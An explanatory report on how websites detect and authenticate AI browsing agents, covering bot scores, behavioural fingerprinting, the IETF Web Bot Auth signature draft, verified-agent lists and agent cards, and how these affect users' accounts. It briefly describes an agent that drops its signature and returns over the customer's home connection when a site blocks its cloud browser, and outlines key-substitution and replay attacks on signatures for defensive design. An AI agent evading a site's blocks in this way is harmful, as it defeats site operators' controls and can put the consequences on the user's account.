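# How websites identify AI agents, and what it means for the user's account standing

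## How websites judge accounts, and what an AI agent changes

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for someone. Many agents use a web browser to open pages, fill in forms, compare prices and place orders, often while logged in to an account that belongs to the person or firm they work for (the user). The company that runs the agent is its operator, and the website, shop or platform that receives its requests is the site. Since 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many internet standards, network companies such as Cloudflare and Akamai, and the card networks Visa and Mastercard have worked on ways for agents to identify themselves to sites cryptographically. This would help sites distinguish the automation they want from the automation they don't. Whether it would also make the user's account safer from limits and closure is less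 clear, and depends on how sites judge accounts today.

### Scoring a visitor

A website receives little information about whoever sends it a request. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) sorts the available signals into three groups. Some come with every request, most importantly the IP address, which identifies an internet connection. The visitor's software optionally sends others, such as login details or the User-Agent string, a line of text that names the browser. The server records the rest, such as the time the request arrived. A script on the page can add a browser fingerprint, a combination of screen size, fonts, time zone, processor and similar details that helps tell one machine from another. It can also record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse.

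Many sites rely on a content delivery network (CDN) to sort these signals. A CDN is a company whose servers stand in front of the site and can check or block requests before they reach it. Cloudflare, one of the largest, gives each request a score from 1 to 99, and a low score means the request probably came from a bot, according to its *Bot scores* documentation.

| Score | Category |
|---|---|
| 0 | Not computed |
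| 1 | Automated |
| 2 to 29 | Likely automated |
| 30 to 99 | Likely human |

Cloudflare calculates the score for large customers in several ways. It compares each request with a database of known malicious fingerprints and gives clear matches a score of 1. A machine-learning model, trained on traffic from across Cloudflare's network, estimates the probability that the visitor is human and produces most of the scores from 2 upwards. An optional third mechanism learns what is normal for a particular site and gives outliers a score of 1. Cloudflare also sets a cookie that tracks a visitor's pattern of requests, so that a single unusual request lowers the score less.

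The site then writes rules based on the score. It might block everything that scores 1 and present a puzzle to everything below 30 on its login page, while letting the same traffic read its articles. The site chooses the threshold, but Cloudflare calculates the score, which can change because Cloudflare often retrains the model. Cloudflare advises customers to check from time to time that their rules still work as intended. Limits on the number of requests work in much the same way. Cloudflare explains that a site that allows each visitor 10 requests a second might allow 100 from an IP address it guesses many people share before it starts to drop any.

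### From the request to the account

A bot score describes one request, but a site can collect scores, fraud-check flags and strikes for broken rules against an account over time. An account's standing is whatever the site holds for or against it and uses to decide on limits, suspension or closure.

Security companies have been designing their products to focus more on accounts. In *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*, Lee gives the example of one account in use from New York, London and San Francisco within five minutes. Whether this traffic is authentic matters more than whether it is automated. The tools in that announcement rate a new account's email address as low, medium or high risk. They also compute a fixed identifier from each user name, so that a site can track an account's behaviour even when the person or program using it changes IP address. This makes sense against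 fraud, since an attacker can change IP addresses far more easily than build up credible accounts. It also makes mistakes more serious for honest users, who can retry a blocked request but may be left with a mark on their account.

The triggers that platforms publish are vague. On Runway, a generative AI platform, suspicious use includes automated scripts that send prompts "in rapid succession" and programs that access the service at high volume. Flowith's *Why is my account banned or under review?* lists an abnormal number of login devices or IP addresses as one ground for a suspension review, which initially takes three to seven days. Neither list gives numerical thresholds for these triggers.

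A user who loses an account may learn little about why. In April 2026, Anthropic revoked the account of Peter Steinberger, who created the agent platform OpenClaw, and restored it within hours. The email to him cited "suspicious signals associated with your account", as quoted in Mint's *Anthropic blocks OpenClaw's founder from accessing Claude AI, reverses decision in hours*. Steinberger guessed that his work on connecting OpenClaw to Anthropic's model had triggered the ban, but Anthropic gave no official reason.

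### What an agent upsets

Checks of this kind rest on assumptions about people. Gradient's *The Web Is Too Human for Agents* (2026), an essay by an investor with money in agent companies, names several. The "impossible travel" rule raises an alarm when one account logs in from New York and then from Singapore 20 minutes later, because a person could not make the trip in that time. Device fingerprinting is based on each person using one device, and rate limits are based on how fast people click. An agent can violate all three assumptions while doing exactly what its user asked. It does not tire or stop to read, so it can send many requests in quick succession at any hour. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft on how bots might authenticate without revealing their identity, lists high volume and short gaps between requests among the signs of bot-like traffic that a site may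 use as grounds to restrict access.

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, measured how agents and people differ in typing and mouse movement. They built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum, ran seven agents through the tasks 1,000 times each, and had 56 students do the same tasks on their own computers. Three of the agents typed key by key, averaging between 1.4 and 9.5 milliseconds between keystrokes, and their gaps were far shorter and more regular than the students'. The other four pasted their text or filled the field by program, though one of them switched to keystrokes when told to. With all seven agents, the pointer jumped straight to whatever the agent clicked, without moving across the page.

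Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on this behaviour, and it distinguished the agents from the students, and from one another, with an F1 score (a standard measure of accuracy) of 0.9994 out of 1. This result calls for some caution, because the classifier was trained on the same agents doing the same three tasks. When the researchers held one task back for the test, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, and it rose above 0.93 only when they added browser fingerprints. The students are also a narrow sample of people. Still, current agents do little to pass for human, and a site that looks for them can find many of them.

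A website can recognise an agent without knowing which customer is using it. Some agents run on their operator's machines in the cloud. Manus, one of the two cloud agents in the study, showed the same browser fingerprint in about 97% of its sessions: a small Linux machine with no installed fonts and its clock set to universal time. Among the students, the most common fingerprint covered 12.5% of sessions. All the Manus sessions came from one research team, so the 97% figure does not directly show how similar different customers look. But the fingerprint evidently came from Manus's equipment rather than a customer's laptop, so many customers of such an agent are likely to look alike. A rule that a site writes against one customer's abuse can then affect other customers too.

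Other agents, such as Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, run in a browser on the user's computer. They send requests over the user's home connection with an ordinary browser's User-Agent string, so the site may take the agent for the user and record the agent's conduct as the user's. *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying reporting by Axios, describes agents that entered customers' bank accounts and in some cases attempted transactions. The banks found it hard to tell an agent from a person, or to establish whether the customer had given the instruction. JPMorgan, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley are among those that have responded by blocking agents and changing their terms of service. Giving an agent the account password can also breach the bank's terms, since many banks forbid customers to share access with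 anyone.

### Older ways of recognising a bot

Sites have always wanted to let some bots in, such as the crawlers that fetch pages for search engines. *Web Bot Auth* (Nottingham, 2025), a proposal for an IETF working group, lists the three usual ways to recognise these bots: the User-Agent string, the IP address and reverse DNS. Operators and sites have also used shared keys, and all four methods have known weaknesses.

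A bot states its name in the **User-Agent string**, but any other program can state the same name. An agent that drives a Chrome browser also has an honest reason to call itself Chrome, because sites adapt their pages to the browser named there. Meunier (2025), in *Web bot auth Glossary*, calls the string overloaded because it has to both get the page displayed properly and mark the traffic as an agent's.

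**IP address lists.** The operator publishes the addresses from which its bots connect. When Cloudflare proposed a replacement in May 2025, it objected that the ranges change and that one address may serve many users, several products of one company, or several companies on the same rented infrastructure. Meunier adds that ownership is unclear. A cloud company lists a block of addresses as its own, the agent's operator lists the same block, and little ties the block to the firm that rents the machines. A firm can buy its own addresses, but that is slow and expensive, and the addresses may come with a bad history from a previous owner.

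In a **reverse DNS** lookup, the site finds the domain name registered for an IP address and checks that it belongs to the company the bot claims to come from. This is harder to fake than a line of text, and it works well for a search engine with its own network. For a rented cloud machine, the name usually identifies only the cloud company.

With a **shared key**, the operator agrees on a secret with the site and sends it with each request. This is manageable for two partners, but an agent that might visit any site on the web would need a separate secret for each one. A secret also becomes harder to replace and more likely to leak as more parties hold copies of it.

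Akamai, which sells bot detection, calls recognizing good bots "a game of guesswork" and advises sites to check at least two factors. Wang and colleagues tested seven agents against the AI-bot controls in Cloudflare's free plan, which is more basic than the full scoring system. The controls stopped only Manus, and the other six agents completed their tasks. Manus is in Cloudflare's public directory of verified bots, and the researchers think the block probably worked because Manus identifies itself.

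### Public-key signatures

A public-key signature removes the need for a shared secret. The operator generates two long numbers, a private key and a public key, which are mathematically linked so that nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. It keeps the private key and publishes the other. To sign a message, the operator's software combines the message with the private key to produce a short string, the signature. Anyone who has the public key can check the signature against the message, and the check succeeds only if the matching private key made the signature and the message has not changed since. Being able to check signatures does not let a site forge them, so the operator can safely use the same pair of keys with every site. In another draft from 2025, Meunier proposes that operators sign every request from their bots this way, and the draft standard Web Bot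 Auth is based on that idea. A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed the request, but not whether the holder is honest or why it sent the request.

### Five things that are easily confused

Discussions of agent identity often fail to distinguish between identification, authentication, delegation, authorisation and reputation. The differences are easier to see in an everyday example. Mr Okafor is ill, so his neighbour Anna goes to the pharmacy to collect his medicine.

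At the counter Anna gives her name, which is identification. Authentication happens when she shows her identity card, so that the pharmacist can believe the name. Neither step shows that Mr Okafor sent her, so she also hands over a note in which he permits her to collect this one prescription today, which is delegation. Authorisation is the pharmacist's decision whether to give her the medicine. The pharmacist may refuse despite the note, for instance because the pharmacy releases that drug only to the patient in person. Reputation is what the pharmacist remembers afterwards. If Anna shouts at the staff, they may remember her, or they may associate Mr Okafor's prescriptions with trouble.

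A User-Agent string provides only identification, while a signature adds authentication, usually of the operator. The banks' problem is mostly delegation, because even a bank that has recognised an agent does not know what the customer allowed it to do. Account standing is a form of reputation, and a user of an agent faces the same problem as Mr Okafor at the pharmacy counter, where Anna's conduct can end up on his record. Meunier similarly distinguishes between credentials that identify a provider, credentials that identify a user's account, and credentials that show only some attribute, such as being a long-standing customer, without showing who the holder is. A scheme can identify the provider very well without doing either of the other two.

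### The claim and its rival

Applied to the user's account, the case for agent identification is that it makes the risk attributable and visible. An act is attributable if the site can assign it, on evidence, to the operator, to the user or to a third party. Standing is visible if the affected user or agent can learn of it before a penalty falls. For the whole claim to hold, five premises have to be true:

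1. The site can tell which agent sent a request.
2. The site can tell which user the agent served, and what that user permitted.
3. The site keeps the agent's faults apart from the user's standing.
4. The user or the agent learns of falling standing in time to do something about it.
5. Enough agents identify themselves for any of this to matter.

Cryptography can largely establish premise 1 and partly establish premise 2. Premises 3 and 4 concern what a site does with its own records, which no signature on an incoming request can show. Premise 5 depends on incentives, because an agent that expects worse treatment once a site recognises it has a reason not to identify itself.

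The stated aims of the standards work serve sites and operators more than users. The charter of the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* working group gives these reasons for the work: sites want to manage access and their resources, they may want to offer automated traffic a different level of service, and both bots and sites want protection against impersonation and damage to their reputation. Akamai likewise promises website owners "more in-depth visibility" from the new credentials.

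Some early evidence supports the rival claim that the new schemes add one more score and leave the old ones in place. Cloudflare's service that lets agents use browsers on its machines has signed its requests since the company launched Web Bot Auth in May 2025. That August, Lee reported in *The age of agents* that the service's traffic still always received a bot score of 1, the lowest possible, which correctly marks it as automated. Lee also announced a separate category for signed agents, which sites would soon be able to use in their rules to admit such traffic whatever its score. But a site whose rules use only the score will treat a signed agent as it did before. Wang and colleagues recommend behavioural fingerprinting as a fallback for unsigned traffic, which would keep both systems in use. The rival claim would be much weaker if sites began to record an agent's faults against the operator's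 key instead of the user's account.

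## Proving which agent sent a request: Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth, the draft standard for signed requests, bears mainly on premise 1, that a site can tell which agent sent a request. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that a site can use it to establish which service sent a request, where previously it had to take the sender's word. The specification, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), supports a narrower conclusion, because it sets out what a site learns from a valid signature but leaves open who is behind the signature. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google.

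Meunier and Major's protocol is meant to let a site recognize a party it has dealt with before and, if it chooses, link that party to something else it can look up, such as a domain name. The two sides should need no prior arrangement, which rules out shared keys. Meunier and Major also want the change to be small for the site's staff, who now search their logs for an IP address and a User-Agent string and would instead search for an identifier they can verify.

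### From individual drafts to a working group

Browsers and other programs use HTTP to request pages from websites. HTTP Message Signatures, the IETF standard RFC 9421, lets senders sign chosen parts of an HTTP message. According to IETF's *I-D Action* (2021), the announcement of an early draft, the standard has to work even if the signer doesn't know the full message or the message changes on its way. For example, a CDN often adds or rewrites lines in a request before passing it on, which would invalidate a signature over the whole request.

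In spring 2025, Meunier gave the IETF's HTTP group a live demonstration and presented two drafts that applied this standard to bots. One proposed a fixed place for operators to publish their keys. The other, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier, 2025), described how automated clients would sign requests with those keys. Both were individual drafts, which anyone may submit and which have no formal standing.

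Cloudflare already had open-source code when a working group was first requested, but the request left most uses by AI agents out of scope as "more uncertain and complex". At a meeting in Madrid in July 2025, participants raised concerns about the scope and about whether the work was achievable. A longer discussion after the meeting led to several changes in the proposed charter, according to IETF's *Web Bot Authentication*. The IESG, the steering group that approves IETF standards, issued the founding notice on 23 October 2025. The notice, *WG Action* (2025), includes AI agents that act for users.

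The work has taken longer than planned. The charter required the group to send its specification to the steering group in April 2026, but in March Meunier and Major were still revising the individual draft, now under both their names. Over the summer they merged the two drafts into one and changed its intended status from informational to standards track, the category for documents meant to become internet standards. The working group adopted the result as a basis for its work on 1 September 2026, but the steering group has yet to approve it. This first working-group version expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer one replaces it. The protocol also has some competition. On its July agenda, the IETF (2026) set aside 40 minutes for it and another 40 for a proposal to let bots authenticate anonymously.

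### Keys and where to find them

An operator publishes its public key in a key directory, a small file at a fixed path on its own domain:

`/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`

Web standards reserve paths that begin with "/.well-known/" for files like this one, so whoever runs the domain vouches for the keys in the file. The operator must serve the file over HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, which lets the site confirm which domain the file came from.

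Each key in a directory has its own entry. The sample directory in Meunier and Major has one entry, for an Ed25519 key (Ed25519 is a common signature method). The entry gives the public key as 43 characters of text, a key ID, and two dates 30 days apart between which the key is valid. The key ID is a hash of the public key, meaning a short string that a fixed calculation produces from the key. A different key produces a different ID, and a site can repeat the calculation to check that each ID matches its key.

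Operators may also publish keys at an ordinary web address, either as a plain list or inside a document that describes their software. This gives the site weaker evidence of who is responsible than keys at the reserved path, which identify the whole domain. Many hosting companies let customers put files at their own paths under a shared domain, so keys at an ordinary path identify only that address.

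### One signed request

Meunier and Major provide test data that shows the process on a small scale. An agent wants a page from example.com, and its operator publishes its keys at signature-agent.test. Before it sends the request, the agent's software composes a short text called the signature base, which has three lines:

| Line | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `"@authority": example.com` | The authority, which is the domain name of the site that the agent is contacting |
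| `"signature-agent";key="agent2": "https://signature-agent.test"` | The address of the operator's keys |
| `"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="agent2")` | The parts of the request that the signature covers |

The third line then continues with these parameters:

| Parameter | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| created | Time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970 | 1735689600, which is midnight UTC on 1 January 2025 |
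| keyid | The key that verifies the signature | A hash that begins with "poqk" |
| alg | Signature method | Ed25519 |
| expires | Time after which the signature no longer counts | 4889289600, which falls in December 2124 |
| nonce | Random string that helps a site notice repeats | A string that begins with "n9p4" |
| tag | Purpose of the signature | web-bot-auth |

The method and the nonce are optional, and the other four parameters are required. The signature must also cover the key address and either the authority or the full address of the requested page. The lifetime of almost 100 years keeps the test data from expiring, and Meunier and Major tell implementers not to copy that lifetime.

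The software signs this text with the private key. It then adds three headers, which are lines of information that accompany a request:

- **Signature-Agent** gives the address of the keys, signature-agent.test.
- **Signature-Input** gives the list of covered parts and the parameters.
- **Signature** gives the signature itself, a string of 88 characters.

The agent doesn't send the signature base, because the site can rebuild it from the request and the headers. Short labels connect the headers, so one request can carry several signatures. In the example, the signature is labeled "sig2" and the key address is labeled "agent2". Meunier and Major added a rule in August 2026 that the two labels should match, so the example probably comes from an earlier version. Some agents still send the key address in an older format without a label, which sites may accept.

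### What the site checks

The site can check the signature itself or leave this to a CDN. Either way, the steps are the same:

1. Read the three headers. If they make no sense, the site may reject the request as faulty.
2. Check that the tag is "web-bot-auth", and look for a stored key with this key ID that came from this key address. If there is none, fetch the directory from signature-agent.test and look there.
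3. Rebuild the signature base, with the domain name from the request that actually arrived.
4. Verify the signature against that text with the public key, and check that it has not expired.

If someone copies the three headers from this request and sends them to a different shop, the check fails. That shop puts its own domain name in the first line of the signature base, so the text differs from what the agent signed. The check also fails if someone changes the key address or extends the expiry date, since the signature covers both.

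The check can end in three ways. The request is verified if everything matches, invalid if the signature, the key or the dates are wrong, and unverified if the site could not obtain what it needed to decide, for instance because the operator's server was down. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat "unverified" as a separate outcome and, while the protocol is still spreading, as one signal among others in their bot management.

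A site keeps a copy of the directory for as long as the operator allows, which is one day in the sample directory, and uses it to verify later requests. If the operator's server does not respond when the site tries to refresh the copy, the site must keep the existing one. Otherwise, a short outage could make all of the operator's agents unrecognisable at many sites at once. If the server responds with a directory that no longer lists a key, that directory overrides the copy.

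Fetching also carries a risk because the sender of the request chooses the address. An attacker could give the address of a machine inside the site's private network and get the site's server to contact it, or the address of a file so large that downloading it ties up the server. Sites should refuse private addresses and limit the size and duration of each download, and they must not follow redirects automatically.

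### Why the identifier is an address

Under the protocol, a site identifies an agent by the address where it found the agent's keys. Operators should replace their keys regularly, and they can do so as often as they like because the site will still recognise the address. If the site instead recorded what it learned about an agent under the agent's key, a new key would look like a new agent, since the key ID depends on the key. A shop that had seen six months of good behaviour from an agent would then have to start again.

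Any sender can write any address in a request's header, so sites must not apply any rule to an address until they have found a key there that verifies the request. Otherwise, anyone could damage an operator's record by sending abusive requests that gave its address.

Sites also have to store each key together with the address it came from. Otherwise, an attacker could publish a key at attacker.test and send a shop a properly signed request, so that the shop stores the key. The attacker then signs a second request with the same key but gives honest-agent.test as the key address. If the shop looks up keys by their ID alone, it finds the stored key, sees that the signature is valid, and records the request under honest-agent.test. The operator of honest-agent.test can't detect or stop this, because the shop never fetches that operator's directory. If the shop looks up the address and key ID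 together, it finds no match, fetches the directory at honest-agent.test, and finds that the attacker's key is not there.

This mistake would be serious for account standing, because an innocent operator, and perhaps its users, would bear the consequences of someone else's conduct. The draft therefore strictly requires lookup by pair, but a site can still implement it incorrectly, and the operator could not find out from the protocol.

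Meunier and Major list eight ways sites might use the identifier. Six need only the address, including limiting the number of requests, setting access rules and grouping log entries by agent. The other two need a domain name: matching a crawler against the names in robots.txt, the file where a site tells crawlers what they may fetch, and reading additional signed information whose value depends on who supplies it.

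An operator decides which of its agents share a key address. If they all use one directory, a site sees a single party. To let sites tell two agents apart, the operator should give each its own keys and directory. Sites ignore anything after a question mark in a key address, because an operator could otherwise create any number of identities from one file.

### Replacing a key and losing one

To replace a key, an operator first adds the new one to its directory alongside the old one. Sites pick up the new key as they refresh their copies of the directory. The operator then starts signing requests with the new key and later removes the old one.

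An operator follows the same procedure when a key is stolen, but the protocol has no way to revoke the key by telling sites immediately that it is no longer valid. The operator can remove the key from its directory, but each site will keep accepting it until the site's stored copy of the directory expires. If copies last one day, as in the sample directory, a thief could keep using the key at some sites for up to a day after its removal.

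Meunier and Major call short signature lifetimes the only measure that works faster. They help if someone has copied a signature, but do little against a thief who has the private key and can sign new requests until the site refreshes its copy of the operator's public keys. Until then, the thief's requests would carry valid signatures, and the site would have good reason to blame the operator for them. The site could shorten this period by refreshing more often, but that would create more traffic.

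### Copying a signature

Someone who cannot sign requests may still be able to reuse an agent's signature, which is known as replay. What they can do with it depends on what the signature covers. The signature in the example covers only the minimum, the site's domain name and the key address, so it fits any request to that site until it expires. If an agent signed a request to read a product page, somebody who obtained the headers could attach them to a request to change a delivery address. That person would still need to be logged in to the user's account, but the site would attribute the request to the agent.

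Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the headers in transit, so a thief would typically need access to either end of the connection, a proxy in between or a log file. Meunier and Major also warn operators against asking users to paste long-lived signatures into other companies' tools.

They recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, which is long for an agent that completes a purchase in minutes. They also encourage operators to cover more of the request:

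| Covered part | What the signature is then tied to |
|---|---|
| @authority | The site's domain name |
| @method | The type of request, such as reading a page or submitting a form |
| @path | One page or resource |
| @query-param | Particular values after the question mark in the page's address |
| @target-uri | The full address, including those values |
| Content-Digest | The body, meaning the data that the request submits |

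An operator can comply with the draft by signing only the required minimum. For accounts, the most important part this leaves out is the request body, which usually carries the details when an agent places an order or posts a message. To cover the body, the agent computes a hash of it, sends the hash in a Content-Digest header and signs that header. Meunier and Major decided not to require this because most automated traffic only reads pages, and because every agent would have to hold the complete body in memory before starting to send it. Their choice is sensible for crawlers but doesn't suit agents that shop.

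A nonce can help prevent replay if the site records the nonces it has seen and refuses repeats. On a large site, many servers have to share this record and update it instantly, so the draft lets each site decide whether to do this. A site that wants better protection can ask the agent for a new signature with a nonce. Agents have a small incentive to reuse signatures because it saves data, though the draft advises against it. When a header stays the same over one connection, the software can send it once and then refer back to it, but it has to send each new signature in full.

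A week after the working group formed, Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, wrote to the HTTP group that he and a colleague feared the mechanism "may be insufficient for the security of the use case". They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copy would fail on any other connection. The September 2026 draft instead ties signatures only to the request, so they remain valid when a proxy forwards the request over a new connection. Many sites are behind a CDN that forwards requests this way, and tying signatures to the connection would make it harder for those sites to check them themselves.

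### What a valid signature proves

When all the checks succeed, the site knows that the holder of a key signed the covered parts of the request, and that the server at a given address was publishing that key when the site, or a service working for it, fetched the directory. The site cannot forge this signature, so it is better evidence than a message authenticated with a shared key, which either side could have written.

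Meunier and Major note that the site does not learn who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether the request is authorised. A domain name may suggest an operator, but anyone can register a domain that resembles a well-known company's. A site that wants to know more needs another source, such as a list of vetted operators. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a file in which operators describe their identity, their purpose and how many requests to expect. The operators would write these descriptions themselves, and the signature would not show that they are true.

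Although an operator can't easily steal another's good reputation, it can easily abandon an address with a bad one and switch to a new address. The protocol doesn't prevent this, and its designers say they built it for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. Blocking an address therefore achieves little if the site gives generous access to addresses it has never seen before.

Many agents rent a browser that runs on another company's machines, so both companies may want to sign the same request. Meunier and Major describe a request from an agent that belongs to Alice and uses a remote browser. The agent signs first. The browser company then adds its own signature, which also covers the agent's signature and everything the agent signed. The site verifies each signature separately and can tell that the browser company forwarded a request the agent had already signed. It cannot infer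 that Alice's agent authorised the browser company to act for it. If only the browser company signs, the signature identifies only that company, and all the agents that rent its browsers look alike to the site.

### What the draft leaves out

The protocol does not authenticate the user or define delegation or authorisation, so a shop that verifies a signature does not learn who the agent is buying for or what that person permitted. A separate specification may cover delegation later. Visa and Mastercard have built their own payment schemes on top of the same signatures.

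The absence of the user is partly deliberate. If a key belonged to one person, every site that saw it could recognise that person, and sites could combine their records into a profile. Meunier and Major therefore prefer keys that stand for a company, a role or a product, and they advise operators not to sign information that would let others link a user's activities in different places. Their own remote browser example shows how easily this can happen, because the agent's address contains Alice's name. The advice protects users' privacy, but it also means that a site that traces a signature to its source finds a company with perhaps millions of customers.

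The draft also does not define how trust in an agent grows or declines, and it gives sites no way to share their opinions of an agent. The IETF working group's charter likewise puts tracking bots' reputation and assigning it to them out of scope. As far as the protocol is concerned, an agent that one shop has banned can arrive at the next with a clean record, and a good record does not carry over either. Companies that verify signatures for many sites could still pool what they observe, but under their own rules. The draft leaves each site to decide whether to record an agent's misconduct under the agent's address, the user's account or both.

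### Requests without a signature

Most web requests carry no signature, and these unsigned requests come from both people and programs. Meunier and Major insist that a site cannot tell from a missing signature whether the sender is automated or human, or whether it has something to hide. The draft does not require sites to treat unsigned requests differently or, in their words, give them "grounds to" do so. The charter also excludes techniques for telling non-participating bots from people.

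OpenAI's agent Dots shows why this caution makes sense. Akamai's Maynard reports in *Des agents silencieux sont déjà présents sur votre site* that Dots signs its requests when it works in the cloud but not when it works on the customer's computer. OpenAI advises customers to have the agent use their own computer if a site blocks its cloud browser. A site that blocks the signed version may therefore get the same agent back unsigned, over the customer's home connection. The site is then much more likely to hold the agent's actions against the customer, because no signature links them to anyone else.

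For such traffic, sites must rely on the scores and fingerprints they already use. Meunier and Major expect the old and new methods to coexist while the protocol spreads, and they advise sites that cannot verify a signature to leave the request to their existing bot management. This partly agrees with the rival claim, since a site can add signatures to its defences without removing anything. But a bot score is an estimate, whereas anyone with the public key can repeat a signature check.

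### How far premise 1 holds

When a shop tries to trace a fraudulent order, what it can prove depends on what the request's signature covered. If a valid signature covered the type of request, the path and a hash of the body, the shop can show that someone with the operator's private key signed that order. The operator could still say that someone stole its key, but it would have to explain how. If the signature covered only the shop's domain name, the shop can show only that someone used the operator's key to sign some request to it within the signature's lifetime, and the operator can reply that somebody copied the headers. If there was no signature, the shop has only its older signals, which may well point to the user.

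Premise 1 is true only of agents that sign, provided that the site stores keys correctly and that "which agent" means the address where the keys are. For those agents, signatures are an improvement on User-Agent strings and IP addresses. A site can use them to recognise a regular visitor, but it can assign a single disputed act to an operator only if the operator signs more than the minimum. Even a sound signature identifies only one of the parties. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* reports that, as of November 2026, websites can increasingly identify agents, but not necessarily the people behind them or what those people authorised.

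## Deciding which identified agents to trust

A shop that has verified an agent's signature knows the address where the agent's operator publishes its keys, but it may never have heard of that operator. The shop still has to decide whether the agent may read pages, log in or pay. Akamai describes Web Bot Auth as a way to verify origin rather than to define trust, and Meunier and Major also leave the decision to each site. Few shops have the staff to investigate hundreds of operators, so many will rely on a list someone else maintains.

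### Cloudflare's signed agents

Cloudflare's verified bots programme, a list of crawlers and other useful bots, has accepted message signatures as proof of identity since 1 July 2025, according to Rijo. That August the company added a second category, signed agents. Lee bases the distinction on who directs the software. OpenAI's crawler GPTBot does the same job every day, fetching and indexing pages for OpenAI. An agent that books a flight to New York works for the person who asked for it, and its next user may want something different.

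Lee sets three conditions for a signed agent. End users, rather than a single company, must generally direct it. The infrastructure or remote browser it runs on must sign its requests with Web Bot Auth, and Cloudflare checks the signatures. The agent must also comply with Cloudflare's policy. The first signed agents from outside Cloudflare were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Block's open-source agent Goose, and the remote browser services Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare added its own browser service the same day.

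Cloudflare's URL Scanner, a tool that inspects web addresses, runs on that service and is a verified bot, because a single owner directs it and it always signs as itself. The browser service doesn't qualify, because its customers direct it. An entry for a browser service is therefore a reason to trust the company that rents out the browsers, but a much weaker reason to trust what customers do with them.

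To get listed, an operator registers its key directory and fills in a form in Cloudflare's dashboard. According to Biometric Update, the agent must identify itself securely, behave as it claims and commit no abuse. If Cloudflare rejects the application, the dashboard doesn't show why, and Cloudflare tells operators to ask support. Accepted agents appear in a public directory, where anyone can look up how much traffic Cloudflare sees from them. By November 2026, Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents had more than 800 entries, and Cloudflare was receiving about 50 applications a week.

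An operator can also lose its status. Cloudflare's examples of breaches include traffic that doesn't match the stated purpose, unpatched vulnerabilities, and IP addresses that an attacker has taken over. After repeated violations, Cloudflare may revoke the status of every bot and agent the organisation runs. Sites would then no longer recognise the operator's agent, even when honest customers use it.

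### From the list to a site's rules

Being listed doesn't change an agent's bot score, but Cloudflare's large customers can make exceptions for signed agents in their security rules. For example, a shop can block every request that scores below 30 except those from signed agents, and omit that exception on its login page. Agent Community's critical essay *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* describes the signature as one more input to Cloudflare's existing scores, fingerprints and categories. This is close to the rival claim that agent identification only adds another score, but a rule that exempts signed agents overrides the score.

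Until July 2026, Cloudflare allowed all verified bots by default, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare changes AI crawler access rules* (2026). Verification now confirms only a bot's identity. Whether the bot gets in depends on the site's policy for its class, which for AI traffic is Search, Agent or Training. Cloudflare's defaults for new domains, for instance, block the Agent class on pages with advertisements. Its documentation still calls the list of verified services a "global allowlist" and recommends that most sites allow verified bots and agents, but being listed no longer guarantees admission. A policy for a whole class also doesn't distinguish between careful and careless operators.

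On 4 November 2026, Cloudflare announced tools that give sites finer control over personal agents, which run errands for individuals, in *See the agents, set the terms* (2026). Biometric Update reports that a site can now see how many requests each agent sends, which pages it requests and what errors it causes. The site can also allow, restrict or block agents everywhere or on particular pages. A ticket seller could let agents read its event listings but keep them out of the checkout. The error figures could also help a site work out who is responsible for a problem. If one agent suddenly causes thousands of failed logins at a bank, the bank has reason to investigate the agent before suspecting the customers whose accounts are involved. However, the agent's users don't receive these figures.

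When Akamai receives a signed request, its servers first check the signature. If it is valid, Akamai classifies the request as validated-bot traffic in its own bot directory, and the customer's policy determines whether to allow, challenge, delay or block it. Cloudflare has taken much the same approach since July, checking the signature and sorting the traffic but letting the site choose how to respond.

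A site can easily skip the second step. Edge Network, another provider, publishes sample code for sites that use its human-verification check. The code sends any agent with a verified signature to the site's programming interface without checking whether the site trusts the agent's domain. It lets in visitors without one if they score at least 40 and blocks the rest, which a comment in the code describes as "automation that refused to identify itself". Meunier and Major, however, warn against inferring anything from a missing signature. A person whose unusual browser earns a score of 35 would be blocked under the same label.

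### Open registries and agent cards

The draft by Guerreiro and colleagues, who work for Cloudflare and Amazon, offers an alternative to a single company's list. It has two parts, a card on which an operator describes its agent and a registry that lists many agents. The card is a small file at a web address that serves as the agent's identity. Almost all its fields are optional. The sample card in the draft includes these:

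| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| client_name | Example Bot | The agent's name |
| contacts | A support email address | Where a site can complain |
| trigger | fetcher | A user starts each request; the alternative, "crawler", means the software scans by itself |
| purpose | search | What the operator does with the data it collects |
| rfc9309-compliance | false | Whether the operator claims to obey robots.txt |
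| rate-expectation | avg=10rps;max=100rps | Expected requests per second |

To use a card, a site fetches it and checks that the address written inside exactly matches the address it was fetched from. The site then gets the operator's keys, usually from a second address listed in the card. The server at that second address should prove that it holds the private keys. Otherwise, someone could write a card that gives a false name and purpose but points to another operator's keys, and a site might attach the false description to that operator's requests.

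Most of the card's fields suit crawlers better than agents that act for users. No field covers how an operator checks its customers or how it responds when one misuses the agent. A site that receives a complaint about a fraudulent order would find little useful in the card except the contact address. Guerreiro and colleagues also forbid sites from treating the operator's claims as verified behaviour.

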